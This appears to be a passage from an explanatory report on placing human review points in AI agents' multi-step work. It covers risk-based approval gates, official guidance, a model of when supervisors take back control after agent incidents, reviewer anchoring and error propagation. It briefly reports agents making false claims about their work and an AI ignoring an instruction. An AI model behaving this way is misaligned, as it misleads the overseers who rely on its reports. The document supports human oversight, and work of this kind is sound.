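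The billing manager knows the accounts well, which makes her more like the expert operators than the students, so the effect may not apply to her in full. NASA accepts the effect in its slides, but adds that designers can reduce it by making the automation transparent enough for people to follow what it is doing. If this is right, the company could show the manager more of how the agent reached its decisions instead of withholding decisions from the agent.

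### What an early filter hides from the last reviewer

A reviewer at the end of the chain can choose only from what reaches her. Suppose the agent has left out the 700 customers who changed plan mid-month. The manager opens the payment file, finds 4,200 names, and checks twenty of them. Each was overcharged by exactly the amount shown. Nothing in the file is wrong, so she approves it. The agent determined who would be paid when it selected the records, even though that was only information work, the kind for which the four-stage model allows the most automation.

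Late review is therefore much better at catching errors that are visible in the file, such as an amount a hundred times too large, than at catching omissions, such as a missing customer.

Omissions are often easier to correct than wrong payments, but some are final. If the 700 customers complain, the company can apologize and pay them a month late, whereas recovering money from people who should never have received it is slow and sometimes impossible. In hiring, however, an agent that screens applications may drop the best candidate before the employer sees a shortlist. Once someone else has taken the job, the mistake is permanent, even if the employer made the final choice carefully.

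The company can also give the last reviewer better evidence. The agent could list the groups it excluded, with the size of each and a few sample accounts. The accounts department could estimate how much extra money the billing fault had brought in. If the estimate is $90,000 and the refunds total $77,000, the manager can tell that something is missing without first guessing what. The estimate has to come from outside the run, because a total the agent calculated from its own list would match the list.

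Both measures strengthen late review by reopening the question of who counts as overcharged. The manager ends up reviewing the decision from step 1, with more information than she would have had at the start but after three steps of work have been built on it.

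## The case for judging each decision by its stakes, not its position

The arguments for early review and for late review both depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the refund run, the step number matters only because it correlates with that harm, so the company could ignore the step number and estimate the harm directly.

In other tasks, position is a poor guide to the stakes. Suppose one agent responds to suspected break-ins and another moves customer records to a new database.

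| Step | Suspected break-in | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Disconnect the payment server** | Count the old records |
| 2 | Collect the access logs | Copy the records |
| 3 | List the accounts an intruder may have seen | **Permanently delete the old records** |
| 4 | Compare the list with last month's | Measure the new database's speed |
| 5 | Write an internal summary | Write an internal summary |

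Disconnecting the server stops every sale, and deleting the old records destroys any that the agent failed to copy. A reviewer at step 1 protects the server but not the records, while a reviewer at step 5 reads two summaries and protects neither. If the company instead asks at each step how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, the agents stop before both the disconnection and the deletion.

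The review rule gives the same answer. Suppose a review costs $200 and catches 80 percent of errors. If there is a 1 percent chance that the copy is incomplete, and losing records would cost $500,000, reviewing the deletion is worth $4,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the summary contains a mistake, and the mistake would cost $500, reviewing the summary is worth $40, which is less than the review costs.

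Once a company has p, d and L for a decision, the step number adds nothing to the calculation. Someone who prefers a positional rule can reply that these tasks are unusual and that early (or late) decisions matter more on average, but that average is useful only if the company can't estimate the stakes of the particular decision.

### Scoring a single action

*AURA* (2025) describes one way to produce such estimates. It scores an action in its context along several dimensions of risk, combines the scores into one number, and brings in a person when the context is ambiguous or the result inconclusive. *AURA-Eval* (2026) is a framework for testing how agents handle risk during a task. Its dimensions include how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or systems it affects, whether anyone can stop it before it takes effect, and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards.

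A company usually needs a few categories instead of a continuous score. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies actions by reversibility and impact, then blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too coarse, the gate stops safe actions, and if they are too fine, they are hard to keep up to date.

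### What official guidance recommends

Recent official guidance largely agrees. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists human oversight as one of ten principles and recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. A company can relax these requirements as its agent demonstrates reliability.

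The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything the user has chosen to approve herself, such as purchases above a certain amount.

One of its case studies is Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, although a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

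*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The European Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as preliminary.

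These organisations know that errors can spread between steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. The six agencies warn that unexpected behaviour in one component can affect later steps. Bengio and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from a single failure.

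However, IMDA's criteria for approval don't include how many later steps rely on a decision. The invented inventory figure is neither irreversible nor obviously unusual, so it would reach a reviewer only if someone recognised it as high-stakes.

Some companies in IMDA's case studies have people check work that later steps rely on. X0PA, which makes recruitment software, involves a person in the shortlist as well as the final selection. The bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and has people review the assessment of the financial documents as well as the finished memo. The "high-stakes" criterion can justify these earlier checks, but only if the company counts an early step's effect on later work as part of its stakes.

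### How much evidence earns more autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access gradually and reducing it again after failures. In the earlier example, the refund agent's autonomy threshold at step 1 was 2 percent, so the company would need evidence that the agent gets fewer than 2 percent of definitions wrong.

If a perfect reviewer checked 149 independent definitions of a similar kind and found no mistakes, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of such definitions were wrong. If the reviewer caught only half of the mistakes, as in that example, the company would need to check 299 definitions and find no mistakes.

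The agent writes one definition per run but calculates thousands of amounts, so evidence builds up faster for repetitive work. However, 4,200 amounts from the same formula provide far fewer than 4,200 independent tests. A company that relaxes reviews only when the evidence supports it may end up reviewing definitions the longest, even though it never decided to be strict about early steps.

### Taking back control after incidents

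An agent with a good record can still have a bad run. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a supervisor who responds to mistakes during the run. At any time, either the agent works autonomously or a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort to put into checking.

The model divides incidents into false claims about the project and invalid actions. One coding agent in the data tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that some login setup was missing, although it had already inspected a file containing it.

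Each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents. In simplified form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ),

where μ is the background rate, the tₖ are the times of earlier incidents, and φ is the extra risk from each, which fades with time. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process. For example, if the background rate is one incident per hour, and an incident adds two per hour at first but half as much after every ten minutes, the rate is 3 immediately after the incident and 1.5 twenty minutes later. The model assumes that checking by a person reduces the extra risk.

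The supervisor's policy balances the value of the work against operating costs, checking, handovers and unstable results. Yan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, giving it a fading memory of past incidents. In the run they illustrate, the policy became more likely to take over after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more likely to hand the work back. Because it controls how soon a handover is likely but not exactly when it happens, it can't serve as an emergency stop.

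In simulated runs that began with the agent in control, a person was in charge 46 percent of the time on average. That share fell to 1 percent when incidents added half the normal extra risk, and rose to 74 percent when they added one and a half times the normal amount. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 percent below its normal level to 25 percent above reduced the person's share from 76 to 14 percent. With the normal settings, the policy did better overall than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

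In the review rule, recent incidents raise p, the estimated chance of error. A decision with a 1 percent chance of error might normally fall below the 2 percent threshold, but if two recent mistakes raise the estimate to 4 percent, the agent has to stop. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold after an incident, and it can happen at any step.

The data give some support for this. Yan and colleagues fitted models with and without a memory of earlier incidents, then compared their predictions on held-out runs. In 78 sessions of coding agents, which contained 52 incidents, memory improved the prediction of when incidents occurred by 10.0 nats, a unit of log likelihood (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6). The observed pattern was therefore about 21 percent more probable per incident under the model with memory. In 9,017 benchmark decisions, 270 of which involved failures such as malformed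 commands, the gain was about 15 percent per failure, and its interval also excluded zero.

The evidence from the coding sessions is thin. Only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one incident, and Yan and colleagues had already explored the data before choosing this test set. On an earlier set of 26 sessions, the gain in predicting timing was much smaller, and its 95 percent interval included zero. Better predictions also don't prove that one mistake caused the next, because some runs may be harder than others, but a supervisor can use the warning in either case.

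The model depends on the supervisor noticing incidents promptly, which is a larger problem for the refund run. If the agent leaves out the 700 customers who changed plan mid-month, no command fails and nothing looks wrong, so the estimate of p stays low and the agent keeps its autonomy.

### Why an early decision can look harmless

Critics of scoring each action can point to the same omission. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the risks of agents, proposes default irreversibility scores of 0 for searching, 0.10 for saving to a file with a version history, 0.80 for sending an email and 0.90 for making a payment. If the refund agent saves its definition in such a file, the decision that excludes 700 people scores 0.10.

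*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for people to work alongside agents, has a similar blind spot. The system's instructions require the agent to get approval before sending an email or making a purchase, but not before running an ordinary search or creating a harmless file.

These ratings are reasonable for the actions themselves, since saving a sentence in a file does no harm. The harm comes from what the agent later does with the sentence. If the company sets L at $500, the cost of rewriting the definition, the autonomy threshold becomes $200 ÷ (0.5 × $500), or 80 percent, so the agent could proceed even if its definition was probably wrong. With the earlier estimate of $20,000, which includes the misdirected payments, the threshold is 2 percent.

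Sometimes nobody can know how much is at stake when the agent makes a decision. A company might ask for a list of overcharged customers for an internal report, and only later decide to pay refunds from it. The agent and its reviewer could both have been right to judge the list low-risk at the time.

### Scoring dependence between steps

The company can keep the review rule and improve its estimate of L. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's impact partly by what happens to its output. The rating is 1 if the agent only retrieves information and no action follows, 5 if an influential human decision-maker uses its recommendations, and 10 if it can write directly to a trading system. The framework rates whole agents, but a company could rate single decisions the same way.

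Another method is to count the later steps that use a result. Software verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets its specification, offers a precedent. Engineers often work strictly from the top down or from the bottom up, but either order can leave a wrong specification undetected until late. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) recommends a less rigid order that prioritizes a low-level part if the proofs of many other parts rely on it.

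In the refund run, four later steps depend on the definition, three on the records, two on the amounts and one on the notices. In a chain like this, the number of dependent steps equals the number of steps left, so ranking decisions by it gives the same order as a rule that is strictest at the start. The rankings differ when a task branches. If the agent also chose a logo for the notices at step 1, that choice would be early but would affect little else.

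A count alone would also give the payments a score of zero, because nothing comes after them. The company therefore has to include the harm at each step:

L = harm at this step + Σ (chance that the error reaches a later step × harm it does there).

This requires a record of which steps use which results. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) builds one from completed runs by linking each command to earlier ones that wrote a file it reads or printed a value it reuses. But the refund agent might follow its definition without reopening the file. *ASCon* (2026) covers such cases by asking a language model to identify links between steps, including when one step sets a goal or constraint that another follows. But *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that if a record omits a dependency through shared data, a search for the affected steps may miss some.

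The company also has to predict the links before the run. It could base the prediction on similar past runs or on a plan like Osprey's, which lists what each step needs and produces. If someone later finds a new use for a result, such as paying refunds from a list made for a report, the company should recalculate the score and review the list before using it.

Finally, an error in a result the agent uses doesn't always carry through, because a later step may correct it. *FALAT* (2026), a method for finding the cause of a failed run, gives low priority to steps whose output the agent never used or later corrected. For each remaining step, it tests whether correcting that step would have produced the right result, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. A company that pays refunds every month could use such tests to learn which decisions usually determine the outcome.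 For a single refund run, the company has only the plan and the manager's judgement of what the agent will build on the definition.

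## Do early choices anchor the people who review later ones?

When the billing manager opens the payment file at step 5, she sees a list, amounts and notices all based on the agent's definition. If this makes the definition more convincing than it would be on its own, she will catch fewer wrong definitions, which are already hard to catch in late review. Suppose she would notice half of them if she considered the question afresh, but only a fifth after reading the finished batch. With the earlier invented figures of a 10 percent chance of error and $20,000 at stake, catching wrong definitions at her review would save $400 on average instead of $1,000.

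An early reviewer can anchor too, but she has read only a definition, while the late reviewer has seen 4,200 customers who fit it.

### Anchoring in the laboratory

In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people given the number 10, and 45 among those given 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

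People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence started with 1, and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little.

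They apply the same idea to plans, which succeed only if every step does. Seven steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time will all succeed only 48 percent of the time. Yet in an experiment they cite, most people chose to bet on seven such successes in a row over a single event with a 50 percent chance. Similarly, a manager who knows that each of the agent's steps is usually right may overestimate the chance that the whole batch is right.

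Anchoring has replicated unusually well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Each of its four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, produced a significant effect in every sample. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after adjustment for publication bias.

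The wheel of fortune result is less certain, because Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes two experiments on prices in which researchers set the anchor by rolling dice in front of the participants and found no effect. Numbers that just happen to be nearby also seem to have little effect. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce such an effect. One of them suggests that people have to think about the anchor explicitly for it to influence them. A reviewer has to think explicitly about the agent's definition and has good reason to believe it is relevant, so it may still anchor her.

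Anchoring is better established than its cause. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure

A reviewer may stick to an early answer for reasons other than anchoring. One is confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis and discount evidence against it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) treats the two as separate. Another is premature closure, which *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) defines as accepting a diagnosis without enough information.

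Any of these could lead the billing manager to miss the 700 customers the agent left out. If she anchors on the agent's count of 4,200, she will find any number near it plausible. Confirmation bias would lead her to check twenty customers on the list and none missing from it. Premature closure would lead her to stop checking as soon as the amounts look right.

Martínez and Martínez criticise an experiment in which a patient's suggestion of a serious illness influenced doctors' diagnoses. The researchers hadn't asked the doctors what they suspected beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the suggestion changed a first impression or started a one-sided search. Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups. Two would receive a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would receive a suggested diagnosis. In each pair, one group would form hypotheses before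 the cue and the other afterwards. Researchers could also record which tests the doctors order, since a doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggestion is showing confirmation bias.

Anchoring and confirmation bias have different remedies. Thinking of alternatives before committing to an answer may be enough to reduce anchoring, but countering confirmation bias often requires deliberately looking for evidence against the favoured answer. For the refunds, that would mean checking a sample of the customers the agent excluded. Researchers usually describe what they find in medical settings as anchoring, but most of that evidence can't separate the two biases.

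### Heart failure in the triage note

The best evidence from real decisions comes from emergency departments in American veterans' hospitals. Heart failure often makes people short of breath, and so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with diagnosed heart failure who arrived short of breath. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient. In 4.1 percent of visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath.

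All the patients had heart failure, so the mention added little to their medical records. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for factors such as age, earlier clots, recent surgery, rapid heartbeat and number of recent heart failure admissions.

| Adjusted outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
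| Average time from arrival to test, if tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors were about a third less likely to test for an embolism, and they took 15.5 minutes longer when they did (95 percent interval 5.7 to 25.3). They also more often ordered a blood test that helps to assess heart failure. Yet about the same share of patients turned out to have an embolism within 30 days whether or not their notes mentioned heart failure, which suggests that the note did not identify patients at lower risk. Given the uncertainty in that comparison, the risk could have been about a fifth lower in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, but that would explain only part of the drop in testing.

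The study can't prove that the note caused the difference, because nurses did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it tended to have had it longer and been admitted for it more often. A nurse may have known that a patient had frequent flare-ups, or noticed swollen legs that the data don't record. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was back, so the patient, not the note, may have influenced the doctor. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and the gap in emergency diagnoses is only about seven patients among the roughly 4,400 whose notes mentioned heart failure.

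Aberegg and Graham objected that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers rather than diagnoses. In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accept this and agree that controlled experiments on diagnoses would be useful. The same gap in the research affects the refund case, since a definition of "overcharged" is a category rather than a number.

### Labels that pass from one clinician to the next

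Diagnostic momentum is supposed to build up over several handovers, but most experiments cover only one. For example, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) studied letters in which general practitioners refer patients to hospital, which commonly suggest a diagnosis. They note in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, an experiment with medical interns, that earlier research had linked inaccurate suggestions to errors in doctors' reasoning but had not made clear how this happens.

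Experience may not protect reviewers much from anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included a value from a prior assessment. The participants anchored on that value, and the size of the effect did not vary significantly with their level of training.

*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* tested whether trainee doctors reading written cases follow a source more readily after it has been right several times. Those who had first seen a series of correct suggestions did not accept more of the incorrect ones that followed. This is mildly reassuring for a company whose agent has a good record, but a few cases in an experiment are weak evidence about the effect of working with a reliable agent for months.

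Simulations come closer to the pressure of real work. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) recorded 25 new doctors in 70 simulated emergencies, with a mannequin as the patient and actors as colleagues. Two assessors judged that anchoring occurred in 76 percent of the sessions and premature closure in 79 percent, but the doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in 85 percent. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis, as in the veterans' hospitals.

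There is little direct evidence on handovers. Awanzo and Thompson's review of research on cognitive biases in critical care included 16 articles, three of which reported on anchoring. Two were qualitative studies of physicians and the third analyzed a patient registry, so none was an experiment. The experiments above don't follow one label through a series of clinicians, so they support the claim that an earlier assessment influences the next person, but not the stronger claim that its influence grows with each handover.

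Even if this influence doesn't grow, it could undermine a policy of adding more review points. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the errors that reach them. If they judge independently, 12.5 percent of errors get past all three. But if the second and third reviewers mostly trust the first one's approval and each catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them, about 40 percent get through.

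### Whether the person or the AI judges first

If seeing the AI's answer causes anchoring, asking people to judge before they see it should help. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answers.

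| Outcome | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reports a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings | 76% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings | 67% | 65% |
| Radiologist is right when the AI is right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologist is right when the AI is wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which experts usually agree, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of an earlier panel.

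Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once followed them more often than those who judged first. The AI displayed a red flag when its confidence in a finding was 60 percent or more, and anchoring was clearest at that cutoff. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report the finding by about 24 percentage points among those who saw the answers at once, compared with 11 among those who judged first. The groups barely differed on critical findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into those.

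The last row shows the detection rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists did not repeat. The rate was 66 percent when they judged first and 62 percent otherwise, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers when they judged first, 6 percent instead of 4 percent. With only 19 participants, differences this small could be due to chance.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's. They may have anchored on their own provisional answers instead of the AI's. Keeping those answers hurt their accuracy, because the AI alone was right 94 percent of the time across all findings, compared with 91 percent for the radiologists who saw its answers at once and 90 percent for those who judged first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no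 longer.

A larger trial found little overall difference between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a system based on GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on average, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they consulted it. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

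The AI averaged 87 percent on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial is therefore better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how well they catch bad advice. Some doctors did abandon better answers. When the AI gave a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The doctor's diagnoses also anchored the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them first, but only 3 percent of the time when it had not. The AI sometimes followed the doctor despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. Newer models may do this less. Still, a manager who wants an independent answer from an agent, or from a second AI that checks the agent's work, should leave her own answer out of the request.

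### When following the early answer is reasonable

An early answer is often right, so a reviewer who ignored it would lose information. The LessWrong review argues that much of what researchers call anchoring could be sensible updating, because people reasonably assume that a number in a question is related to the answer. The effect was also larger for the number of babies born each day, which most people know little about, than for the distance from San Francisco to New York. That is what we would expect if people rely more on a hint when they know less. Martínez and Martínez similarly point out that an accurate base rate, such as how common a disease is, can be a useful anchor.

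Suppose there are two possible definitions of "overcharged", and the agent picks the right one 90 percent of the time, while the manager, working alone, does so 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the agent is right and she is wrong in 18 percent of runs, while she is right and the agent is wrong in 8 percent. So when they disagree, the agent is right 69 percent of the time, and if she had to pick an answer immediately, she should pick the agent's.

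But a reviewer can usually investigate before deciding. The disagreement has raised the chance that the agent is wrong from 10 to 31 percent, far above the 2 percent autonomy threshold in the earlier example. The run should therefore stop while she investigates, even though the agent is probably right. If she anchors on the agent's definition instead of forming her own view, she won't get this warning.

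The radiologists' results show the same trade-off, if the small differences are taken at face value. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who judge first would catch 4 more of the errors but reject 18 more of the correct answers, so they would be less accurate overall. Judging first would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a needless objection. For the refunds, a missed error costs $20,000, while an objection takes perhaps an hour of the manager's time.

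The argument from information also weakens along the chain. The agent's definition at step 1 is some evidence of who was overcharged, because the agent looked at the data before writing it. The list, the amounts and the notices add no evidence for the definition, because the agent derived them from it. A manager who finds the definition more convincing because the rest of the batch is consistent with it is counting the same evidence four times.

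### Remedies that researchers have tested

Earlier tests of having people judge before seeing the AI's advice had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe one that found a marginal gain in performance, one that found no anchoring or difference in performance, and one in which people relied less on the AI's wrong advice. Most participants in such studies were not experts. Other experiments showed the AI's advice only on request or after a delay, which improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but people took longer to decide.

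Some evidence also supports changing how people think about the question. Schley and Weingarten found that anchoring was weaker or absent when researchers used incentives or interventions against bias, which suggests that Tversky and Kahneman's result on payment may not hold generally. Martínez and Martínez report growing evidence that structured reflection and comparing hypotheses can improve diagnosis if the method fits the bias. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, but they did not test this.

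The billing company could combine several of these ideas by giving the manager a description of the billing fault and some sample accounts, but withholding the agent's definition until she has written her own. A database query would then apply both definitions to the records and list the customers on whom they differ. If only her definition included people who changed plan mid-month, the 700 missing customers would appear as a group. The company should require her to investigate each difference, because the radiologists who judged first so rarely reconsidered. Using a query is safer than asking the AI to make the comparison. The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues was supposed to list its agreements and disagreements with the doctor, but it omitted them in 10 percent of the cases in which it gave a second opinion.

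The comparison would not reveal the omission if the manager and the agent both forgot the same customers. She would also have to do step 1 herself, and it is easiest to get her unanchored view before the agent has produced anything. If she then gives her definition to the agent as an instruction, she may prevent the mistake, but the company will no longer have two independent answers to compare.

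## Do early errors spread through an AI agent's work?

If the billing manager anchors on a wrong definition and approves it, the agent may carry the mistake through to the payments, or it may notice at step 3 that the figures look odd and go back. An early review is less useful the more often agents repair their own early errors.

### The arithmetic of long chains

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will get 100 steps in a row right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the run, with no chance of recovery.

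Many more runs succeed if the agent later repairs some of its errors. If it repairs 70 percent of them, only 0.3 percent of steps do lasting damage, and 74 percent of runs succeed. If it repairs 90 percent, about 90 percent of runs succeed.

The arithmetic also gives no reason to review early steps more strictly than late ones. An error at step 1 or step 100 ruins the run, so a perfect check of either step raises the chance of success by the same amount.

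Position does matter in a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They studied programs that learn a task, such as driving in a video game, by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover only the situations that the expert got into. Once the program makes a mistake and drifts to the edge of the track, it is in a situation it has never seen, so it is likely to make more mistakes. Suppose it errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, its expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

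T² × ε.

The square arises because a mistake can affect all the steps that remain. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so a mistake at step 1 spoils all T steps, while one at the last step spoils only that step. If ε is 0.1 percent, the program in this worst case gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, nearly four times as many. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

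*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this growth as the inability to get back on track after a mistake. When recovery is possible, the cost can grow much more slowly. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) prove a limit of u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small even in a long task. To lower ε, they let the program act, ask the expert what it should have done, and add the answers to its training data.

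Even a program that only copies an expert can avoid quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its loss in performance can grow in proportion to the number of steps if it uses a suitable training objective, applies the same decision rule at every step, and copies an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

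The T²ε result is therefore a worst case, not a forecast for the refund agent. Today's agents also learn from their own attempts, not only from recordings of experts. Experiments are needed to measure how far an early error spreads in practice.

### Changing one number in a model's reasoning

In two experiments from 2025, researchers inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The results appear to contradict each other.

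Early errors seemed very hard to escape for the two small reasoning models that Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. Such models write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers gave each model questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a correct first step, then with the same step but its answer changed by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

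*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion using grade-school arithmetic problems and an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers took correct solutions, changed a number or reversed an operation (such as subtracting instead of adding), and had the model continue from that point.

| Steps in the solution | Altered step | Error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
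|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Wrong number | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3 | Wrong number | 95.8% | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | Wrong number | 95.8% | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| 2 | 2 | Reversed operation | 98.9% | 54.9% | 44.0 |
| 3 | 2 | Reversed operation | 96.2% | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | Reversed operation | 96.2% | 39.4% | 56.8 |

The number of steps after an error seems to matter more than the number before it. Reversing an operation at step 2 caused a 44-point drop when step 2 was the last step, but only an 18-point drop when another step followed.

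In one of their examples, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. When the researchers changed the number sold from 30 to 25, the model corrected it to 30, which is 120 divided by 4. When they changed the result of the final sum, 90 + 30, from 120 to 115, the model did not correct it. Zhang and colleagues think that a model becomes more committed to its reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation is that no work remains after the last step, so the model has little opportunity to catch the mistake.

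In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the altered "first step" was also a whole solution with a wrong result. They wanted a first step that contained all the reasoning needed for the right answer, so they took the model's final conclusion, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and moved the rest to the beginning. In both experiments, accuracy fell most when the error was in the result of a finished solution, which the model would have had to reject to recover.

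Neither experiment altered a real first decision, such as what the question is asking. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only for changes at step 2 or later, and the change to step 1 in their cookie example was only an arithmetic error. In the refund run, Liao and colleagues' change would be like giving the agent a finished payment batch with a wrong total, and Zhang and colleagues' changes would be like altering an amount partway through or just before payment. A wrong definition of "overcharged" differs from these errors because the agent can do all its later sums correctly without running into a contradiction.

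Liao and colleagues also made two measurements that come closer to a real early error. They cut the model's reasoning at the first "Alternatively", where it starts to try another approach, and asked for an answer based on the reasoning so far. When this first answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40 percent lower on average. This is a correlation, and harder questions may explain part of it, although the gap was also 33 percent among the easier ones. They then built a benchmark of questions with a deliberately faulty first step. Across eight models, performance fell by at most 11.4 percent, far less than in the experiment with whole solutions.

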